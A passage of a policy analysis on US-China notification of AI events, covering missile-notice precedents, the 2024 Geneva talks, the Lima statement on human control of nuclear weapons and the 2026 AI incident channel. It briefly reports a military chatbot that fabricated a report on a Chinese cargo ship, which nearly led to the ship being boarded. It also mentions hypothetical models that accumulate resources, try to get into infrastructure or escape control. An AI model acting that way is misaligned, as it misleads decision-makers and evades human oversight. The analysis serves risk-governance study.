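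Neither notice led to an agreement. In May 2026 Alberque and colleagues still described the Chinese notice as a one-off. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen that November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention launch notices. They also set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

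China's behaviour in 2024 is still useful evidence. China had long tested missiles without notifying Washington, but that year it gave notice of a test that would cross an ocean American forces watch closely. Alberque and colleagues attribute this to how unusual the launch was and to fear of the neighbours' reaction. Whatever the reason, China notified the United States of a launch that was bound to attract attention and that others might have misread.

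### Calls that nobody answered

The two countries have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their militaries, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. Both have a poor record in crises. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that calls on the presidential line went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after American and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence line dormant in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States.

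Karson and Koh also point out that a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice, which would be far too slow if an AI system were spreading through computer networks. Alberque and colleagues note, however, that the rule does not apply in an emergency. A bigger obstacle is that the Communist Party wants political control over any direct contact with the United States, so a Chinese officer who might be able to explain an incident may have no authority to pick up the phone.

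The line has sometimes worked. The two militaries used it in 2018, and China made its first call on it in 2019. In 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used it to tell his counterpart that there would be no surprise. Successful calls are also less likely to become public than failed ones, because governments classify most crisis communications.

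Each side blames the other for the failures. The Pentagon says Beijing cancels military contacts to punish Washington and resumes them as a reward. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* explains that China sees the United States as asking for guardrails and then provoking the crises that make them necessary. Beijing wants to concentrate on preventing crises, while Washington wants communication lines that stay open however bad relations are.

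The two governments have also signed a non-binding memorandum on notifying each other of military activities. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) says that both sides want to reduce misunderstanding and miscalculation, but it names no activity that either side must report.

In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he and China's defence minister had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", as The Watch reported. By July 2026 a Pentagon official was describing communication between the two militaries as "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). After President Xi visited Washington that September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the militaries would sign another memorandum, on crisis communication,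 "as soon as possible". At the same summit, the two countries agreed on the channel for AI incidents. China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026).

The signing took longer than that wording suggested. Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two sides were still negotiating on 15 November. The South China Morning Post attributed the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration, according to Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). So the delay this time may have little to do with Beijing.

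Washington and Moscow exchange routine notices that need no reply, while Washington and Beijing have put most of their effort into emergency phone lines. A phone line depends on someone agreeing to talk during a crisis, and refusing to talk is an easy way to show anger. A notice reaches the other government even if nobody there wants to discuss it. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency messages on any AI channel for a related reason, to keep it working.

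### Four conditions for a notice between rivals

The notices that have lasted longest between rivals mostly share four conditions:

1. The rival would see the event anyway. A long-range missile is visible to warning systems soon after launch.
2. Misreading the event could start a war. This gives the sender its own reason to explain what is happening, because it would suffer from the mistake too.
3. The notice reveals little beyond what the rival will see. Launch notices have lasted, while the exchange of telemetry ended and the joint warning centre never opened.
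4. Both sides do the same thing. Each expects to receive notices as well as send them, and Russia stopped sending notices under the Hague Code when it thought that the United States was not sending any.

Missile launches by the United States and China only partly meet these conditions. Most Chinese tests do not fly towards the United States, so the United States is unlikely to mistake one for an attack, and China thinks giving notice of them would help American intelligence.

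The conditions were drawn from a handful of agreements, so they should be expected to fit those agreements. They are better at explaining why governments promise to notify than what a government does when something goes wrong. India's stray missile met the conditions fairly well, but India still kept quiet for two days, an example of how embarrassment can delay a notice even when silence is dangerous.

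### Three AI events

The table scores AI events against the four conditions, with a missile test for comparison. A score of 1 means the event meets the condition, ½ means it partly does, and 0 means it doesn't. The scores are rough judgements. Deployment has two rows because selling a model to the public is very different from secretly giving it to an army.

| Event | Seen anyway | Misreading could start a war | Notice reveals little | Both sides do it |
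|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a long-range missile | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training run | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Deployment to the public | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or military deployment | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Incident with effects abroad | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |

A training run scores badly. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Nothing sudden happens when a run begins, so no officer has to decide within two minutes whether an attack is real. But a rival that suspects a bid for dominance might attack, so misreading scores ½ rather than 0. The notice reveals a great deal, and the country with the better methods would reveal more, so the last score is only ½.

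Public deployment largely meets every condition except the danger of war. Governments have little need to notify each other of a product launch they can read about in the news. Even so, a brief notice before release could give a rival time to protect its networks.

A secret or military deployment has nearly the opposite scores. A rival that misread an unfamiliar autonomous weapon might well shoot, but it doesn't know the weapon exists, and a notice would reveal it. Governments could borrow from the 1989 agreement on bomber exercises. A state could give 14 days' notice of a large exercise with autonomous aircraft in a certain area, without explaining how the aircraft work. The rival would probably see the exercise anyway.

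An incident with effects abroad is the only AI event in the table without a zero. The rival will notice a failed power grid, though perhaps not its cause, and the sender has good reason to explain that it was an accident. The sender can explain what the system is doing and how to stop it without saying how it was built, though this would reveal some of what the system can do. Neither government can be sure which of them will have the first serious accident, so both can expect to need the other's notices.

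An accident inside a laboratory would score much lower, because the rival would not see it. The 1971 agreement treats nuclear accidents similarly. It requires immediate notice of accidents that could start a war and lets each government decide whether to report most others.

The 1971 agreement also requires a government to report unidentified objects on its warning screens, even if it doesn't know where they came from. Cases in which nobody knows whose system is responsible may be common with AI, so an AI agreement could likewise require each government to report a dangerous system that it detects, whoever built it. Ruhl, for example, imagines a model from a third country that behaves strangely, accumulates resources on stock markets and tries to get into critical infrastructure.

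### Ruhl's proposal

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, proposed in June 2024 that the United States and China sign an AI version of the 1971 agreement. The two countries would report AI incidents over a dedicated hotline or the existing ones. Because the 1971 agreement also covers planned missile launches, Ruhl suggested that the new one could include notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. A 2023 executive order already required American companies to tell their own government about large runs.

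The four conditions favour the part about incidents. One of Ruhl's examples is an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The Chinese military would see the drone and might think it was attacking. A message saying it had malfunctioned would reveal very little. Ruhl admits that China has ignored crisis lines before, but sees this as a reason to build the habit of using them.

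The clause on training runs is much weaker, because a training run is more like designing a missile than launching one. The 1971 agreement requires notice when a missile will fly beyond the launching country's territory towards the other country, but neither it nor the 1988 agreement requires either side to report that its engineers are designing a better missile. The equivalent of a launch is putting the finished model to use, which happens later and may never happen.

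Telemetry from missile tests is the nearest missile precedent for reporting a training run, since both show a rival how well the technology works. Washington and Moscow exchanged telemetry under a treaty that limited their missiles and gave each side something it wanted. By that precedent, the United States and China would be more likely to report training runs as part of an agreement to limit them than as a small first step towards trust. Ruhl hoped that an AI agreement could avoid delicate subjects such as export controls on chips. That may be possible for notices about incidents, but not for notices in which China reports a chip count.

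The 2023 executive order is a weak comparison because a company that reports to its own government can expect it to guard the company's secrets from foreign competitors, whereas a notice to Beijing would go to one of those competitors. President Trump also revoked the order in January 2025.

Ruhl's clause would become more attractive if each country could detect the other's large runs, because a notice would then give away less. It would also help if each began to treat an unexplained run as a possible bid for dominance, since the country running it would have more reason to explain. The two governments could also make the notice as vague as the one for a submarine launch, saying only, for example, that a run above 10²⁶ FLOP will start somewhere in the country within three months. But a country with many large laboratories could truthfully send that message every quarter, and its rival would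 learn almost nothing from it.

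## The 2024 Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first official talks on AI. The meeting produced no agreement, and two years later the two governments had not held a second round. But in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. People who hope the two countries will one day notify each other of AI work can cite the Lima statement as proof that they can agree on something.

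### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi authorised the talks at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Americans had to push hard for them, and that Beijing, unhappy about export controls, at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder". Beijing changed its mind when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

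The presidents wanted government experts to address "the risks associated with advanced AI systems", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The AI deal was the slowest of the three Woodside deals to start. By the time the delegations reached Geneva, the two militaries had already met and talks on fentanyl were under way, as Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) noted.

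American officials also set limits before the talks, telling reporters that they did not want a joint statement or any research cooperation, and that their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). This ruled out chip controls, the subject Beijing cared about most.

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American delegation, which also included officials from the Department of Commerce. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, which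 Geopolitechs (2024) translated, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

The two governments published separate accounts, which overlap very little:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | Both sides described their approaches to safety and risk management | Both sides exchanged views on risks and global governance |
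| Complaint | China's "misuse of AI" | American "restrictions and pressure" |
| Who should set the rules | A global consensus, with no institution named | The United Nations should lead |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in California |
| Nuclear weapons and military AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. According to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), the Americans did not explain what misuse they meant. The Chinese complaint is easier to interpret. Washington had tightened its chip rules several times in 18 months. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (Global Times, 2024), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cited a Reuters report from earlier that month that the Biden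 administration was planning to restrict access to the most advanced AI models as well.

### Military AI or runaway AI

Later accounts disagree about what the talks were for. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that they focused on military applications. But Singer (2026) says in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks AI could cause. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* likewise reports that the Americans were worried about "runaway AI".

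Reports from the time partly support both. In the briefing before the talks, an American official emphasized advanced systems and their technical risks, but Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), which drew on the same briefing, said delegates would also discuss the roles of AI in military and national security matters. When reporters asked whether the two countries might rule out using AI in nuclear command, the officials would not "pre-judge any specifics". After the meeting, The Japan Times reported that both sides had stressed a shared desire to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

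The Americans probably wanted to discuss mainly frontier risks, with nuclear weapons as one item among several. The Woodside mandate concerned advanced systems, and no defence official was listed, which would be odd for talks mainly about military AI. Camp and Bachman report that some American officials hoped for an early pledge on nuclear weapons, which would explain why the subject came up. The Chinese delegation seems to have wanted to discuss trade, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the talks drifted in that direction.

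Notifying a rival of a training run would fall under the discussion of frontier risks. That discussion produced no agreement in 2024, although the two governments did agree on a statement about nuclear weapons.

### What the participants remember

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who did not lead the American delegation, said the Chinese found talk of misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract" because they were less focused than the Americans on very general AI. He added that they tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

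Daniel Remler, a State Department official who took part in the talks, doubted that Beijing was as ignorant of the risks as it claimed, because Chinese technologists follow American AI closely.

If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger could change Chinese officials' minds, whereas on Remler's reading Beijing already understood the danger and preferred not to admit it. Later events in China give Sullivan's view some support. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that a 2024 framework from two bodies under the internet regulator barely covered misuse or loss of control. The 2025 version covered them much more fully, and people involved in it told Sheehan that the government had put these issues on its agenda but had not yet decided what it thought of them. Singer adds that Shanghai AI Lab has since tested models for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his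 own company's. This evidence is not conclusive, because officials can be unsure about a danger and still find it convenient to play it down.

The turn to export controls fits either reading. China's laboratories were short of chips, which made American restrictions its government's most pressing AI problem, so raising them may not have been a diversion. None of the witnesses the newspaper named is Chinese, and a Chinese delegate might remember the Americans as the ones who refused to discuss the main issue.

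These recollections suggest that a proposal for prior notification would have had little appeal to Beijing in 2024. A delegation that thought runaway AI was theoretical would have seen little benefit in a warning about it, and would have expected a chip count to be useful mainly to the officials who ran the American export controls.

### Why there was no second round

Singer blames a mismatch in the delegations, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. They say Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats, so the two sides expected different conversations. The lists of participants only partly support this. Yang was a regional diplomat, while both leaders of the American delegation worked on technology. But China also sent officials from the ministries and the regulator that oversee its AI industry. The lists give agencies rather than job titles for most participants, so they don't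 show how many engineers attended.

Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, puts more weight on poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the 2024 effort "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting could achieve. Better preparation would have helped, but probably less than Hass implies, because before leaving Washington the Americans had publicly refused to negotiate over their controls. More diplomacy might have revealed this disagreement earlier without resolving it. Singer reports that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal, which would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and argues that it should keep rejecting such a deal.

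Sullivan raised AI safety with Xi in Beijing in August 2024, but the American account of the trip listed no results, according to Camp and Bachman. Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue after the presidential election but found them uninterested. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, so for a time the United States did not want the talks either.

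The people who had wanted the talks were still in office for the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, so the change of government can't explain why there was no second meeting in that period. None of these accounts includes a refusal by either side. Most likely, they didn't meet again because neither had much to gain from repeating the first meeting. Sullivan also thought that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, believed in cooperation but saw it as a long-term process and felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

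According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Geneva talks were still the only round of U.S.-China talks on AI in May 2026. By then Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and both governments had become interested in talks again. That interest led to the September agreement on an AI incident channel.

### The sentence from Lima

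Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at a summit in Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that they "affirmed" the following, and the English version of the Chinese account, printed in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), says that they "stressed" it:

> "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons"

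These 13 words are the same in both texts. They don't mention AI, but both governments put them in the paragraph about AI, so the intention is clear enough.

The nuclear sentence appears in both the American account and China's English account, but only the American one adds that the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Beijing is unlikely to have objected to this wording, because it resembles China's own. Camp and Bachman quote a Chinese delegation at a 2023 conference on military AI calling for "a prudent and responsible attitude" from major powers.

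The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, in a joint document for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials then urged China and Russia to do the same. On the day of the Geneva talks, the analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that China's military had not made the commitment, even though human control seemed "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

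How the negotiators reached agreement is mostly unknown. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had also recently declined to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that opposed AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not say, answering only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The identical wording suggests that officials had settled the sentence beforehand, and Sullivan did not correct another reporter who assumed as much.

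### What the sentence leaves out

Neither government defined "human control". The term could describe a president who questions advisers and checks several sources, or an officer who has 30 seconds to confirm a computer's recommendation. The "decision to use" nuclear weapons is just as unclear. It presumably covers the order to launch, but it may not cover earlier steps such as choosing targets, raising the alert level or moving missiles out of their shelters.

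AI in early warning could cause a nuclear war without breaking the presidents' commitment that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. False alarms are then about 100 times as common as genuine ones, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being genuine. A president who knew only the 99.9% figure might well believe a false alarm and order a launch.

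Decision-support software raises a similar problem. If it ranks the possible responses and leaves some out, the person choosing from the list has less control than they appear to. Both countries could build such systems and truthfully say they were keeping to the Lima statement. The statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons or AI that attacks the other side's command networks.

The presidents did not provide for verification, and it is hard to see how they could have. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. An inspector who learned enough about one to confirm that no software could order a launch might also learn how to disable it. Engineers could also change the software after the inspection.

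Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. The long-term danger, he said, was that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He called human control a good place to start and said further steps would be up to China.

### From human control to notification

The case for treating Lima as a precedent for AI notices can be set out in steps:

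1. The two governments reached an agreement about AI.
2. China had to give something up to reach it.
3. A duty to notify would ask for the same kind of concession.
4. The two governments would therefore probably accept a duty to notify.

The United States and China did reach a limited agreement. Sullivan later called it "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could do something on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that it was not a formal agreement, and that each side kept humans in control of nuclear weapons for its own reasons. In their view, the governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but not whether to follow the policy. The matching wording shows that two governments suspicious of each other could agree on a sentence and publish it on the same day, which was notable after the failure in Geneva.

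The United States gave up nothing by making the statement, since it had held the policy publicly since 2022. It is harder to judge whether China gave anything up. *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024) says that China had never made such a statement before, and it had passed up an opportunity in Seoul. MacCarthy and Schonander may be right that Chinese leaders never meant to let a machine launch their missiles, but those leaders still gave up the freedom to leave the question open, which can be useful to a country that prefers to keep its nuclear plans vague.

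The size of that concession determines how much Lima says about notification. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 20% chance that Beijing would accept a duty to notify, and that a Beijing of this kind would agree to the Lima sentence 95% of the time. If the sentence cost so little that an unwilling Beijing would also have agreed to it 80% of the time, the observer should now put the chance at

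(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23%.

That is hardly any change. If the earlier refusals reflected real reluctance, and an unwilling Beijing would have agreed only 40% of the time, the answer is 37%. The numbers are invented, but most of the public evidence about Lima supports the lower estimate.

The argument is weakest where it compares the Lima statement to a duty to notify. A notice gives a rival a fact it may not have known, such as the size of a training run. The two accounts of the Lima meeting contain no facts about either country's nuclear command system or where either uses AI. China revealed a policy that the United States can't check, and the United States repeated one that was already well known. A duty to notify would also require new disclosures every year, while the presidents had to make their statement only once.

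The incentives to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons also differ from the incentives to notify a rival of AI work. Suppose that keeping humans in control is worth 4 to the country that does it, because it avoids its own accidents, and another 4 to its rival. Each country will then keep humans in control whatever the other does. Now suppose that sending a notice leaves the sender 3 worse off and the receiver 5 better off. If both countries send notices, each gains 2. But a country that receives a notice without sending one gains 5, and the country that sent it loses 3. A notification agreement therefore has to overcome each country's temptation to receive notices without sending any. The Lima statement provides no evidence that the two governments can do this, because keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons involved no such temptation.

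MacCarthy and Schonander regard the independence of the two policies as a strength. They want future AI talks to follow the same pattern, with each side sharing its methods for testing and controlling models without making its own conduct depend on the other's. That could work for safety methods, which a country may be willing to share for its own protection. It is less promising for prior notification, because a government that announced its training runs regardless of what its rival did would reveal its timetable without getting anything in return.

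Sullivan hoped that one agreement would make the next one easier. The record so far is poor, since the two governments held no formal AI talks for at least 18 months after Lima, but this was not a fair test because the new American administration had no interest in them. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. If that is right, even a bad meeting can help produce a later agreement. But the United States had been seeking the nuclear pledge since before Geneva, and Sullivan and Wang were discussing AI separately, so China might have agreed without the talks.

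The Lima statement is somewhat better evidence for incident notices than for notices of training runs. Both governments said publicly that they did not want a machine to start a nuclear war. A government with that fear has a reason to explain quickly if its own AI system does something that looks like an attack.

### Proposals to extend the statement

According to AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and taking the principle to the United Nations. Britain and France already accept it, so Russia would be the important addition.

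Sun's second proposal is to write detailed operational rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and wants China and the United States to agree on red lines instead. This would fill the largest gap in the Lima statement. One rule might require two independent sensors to confirm an attack before an AI system's warning reaches a national leader. Each government could adopt and announce such a rule without describing its sensors. But if either wanted proof, the other would have to give it access to its warning system.

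Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also favours red lines for AI in nuclear command, and would add mutual reporting of safety incidents. But Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment rules written by the United States alone. China might therefore reject a notification form copied from a US state's reporting rules, even if it found every question on the form acceptable.

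On the American side, Camp and Bachman propose official talks on military uses of AI as the natural next step after the Lima statement. Two industry sources told the Los Angeles Times that insiders were advising the Trump administration to seek deals of this kind, each limited to a specific risk, rather than one sweeping agreement.

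## The 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public. Six weeks later China's foreign ministry confirmed that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to restart official talks on AI, which had stopped after the Geneva meeting of 2024. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. This agreement is the closest they have come to notifying each other about frontier AI. But by early December they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident.

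### From Mythos to the May summit

Anthropic let a limited group of organisations use Mythos to strengthen their own systems against the new kind of attack. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The refusal is understandable, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. But Beijing knew that an American company had such a tool, and the refusal left it unable to test how good the tool was. Chinese companies that ran the same software as American ones were exposed to the same flaws and had less help fixing them.

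American officials worried more about criminals and terrorists getting hold of such models. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reported that the two sides quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. After the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and called it one of the summit's three most important achievements. The Chinese announcement gave no details. According to AI Safety in China, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". His remark suggests a wider interest in safety than Bessent's.

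The Chinese delegation in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an academic subject. By 2026 Chinese leaders had more reason to take it seriously, and Karson and Koh list some signs that they did. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control" as a concern. Karson and Koh argue that governments are least likely to bargain over a channel when both fear roughly the same thing, because neither can then demand concessions for taking part.

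Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to begin, and the dispute over AI worsened in the meantime. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. The talks still took place 12 days later, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, and Greer kept chip controls off the agenda.

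Huxiu's commentator thinks a near miss led to the agreement. On 18 September CNN had reported that American military analysts used an AI chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The two governments were already discussing a channel in May, so CNN's story can't have given them the idea, but officials who knew of the near miss may have had it in mind.

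### The September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the 25th, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese State Council published its own list of results the next day, which also appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

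| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

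The two texts are far closer to each other than the separate accounts of the Geneva talks were, so officials must have negotiated most of the wording. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

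AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. It is listed separately from trade, although the trade negotiators had conducted the AI talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of the economic consultations.

The two governments agreed only to establish the channel, so neither government's text shows that it existed in September. Neither text specifies what each side would have to report. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what kinds of notifications each side would give.

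### Whether the dialogue has met

The words "next exchange" imply that the two governments counted the New York talks as the first. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

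In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, as iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported. On 10 November he said the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a separate date.

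Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the Chinese account contains nothing so specific.

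As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, and the two governments could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, but in either case they have published no result.

### Who would answer, and what would trigger an alert

Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States, but Washington has not named an agency to run the channel, and Beijing has not said which body would receive the alerts. Treasury is an odd choice to lead the dialogue or run the channel. The R Street Institute objected in May that Treasury had "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety", and feared that financial officials would make commitments just to have something to announce. An advantage of using Treasury is that Bessent already meets He Lifeng regularly to discuss trade.

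A channel that depends on a few officials may not outlast them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that helped to lead it survived the change of president. The two governments may also want different things from the channel. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the earlier talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like its past climate talks with the United States, while the United States saw them as a specialised forum for managing risks. A government that sees the channel as part of the wider relationship may be more inclined to close it when relations worsen.

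The threshold for an alert is just as unsettled. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the September summit the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Huxiu's commentator says the two sides had not settled who would judge whether a threat was serious enough. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent has named agents that escape control as a main shared risk.

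In November Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about what a government that receives a warning should do next. Bessent's wording would also leave out dangerous models of unknown origin. The 1971 rule on unidentified objects offers a precedent for covering them.

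### A design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote the fullest public design for such a channel. Their provisional proposal, published after the May summit, describes how a channel could work, not what the governments have agreed.

The channel Karson and Koh propose is voluntary, carries only messages and imposes no enforceable duties. The messages would contain technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and similar shared dangers. Governments would raise accusations and deliberate attacks by states elsewhere. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first.

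They suggest that the State Department, which already runs the American end of the nuclear notification link with Moscow, handle the American side together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and knows the companies. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, or let the regulator take the lead. The regulator has technical staff and is close to the leadership, so it might be able to pass a warning to engineers without first referring it to political superiors, though that is a hopeful assumption given how tightly the Communist Party controls contacts with Washington.

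They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised by attackers or misused, and so endangers life or property. The event must also require an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes a slow decline in a model's performance.

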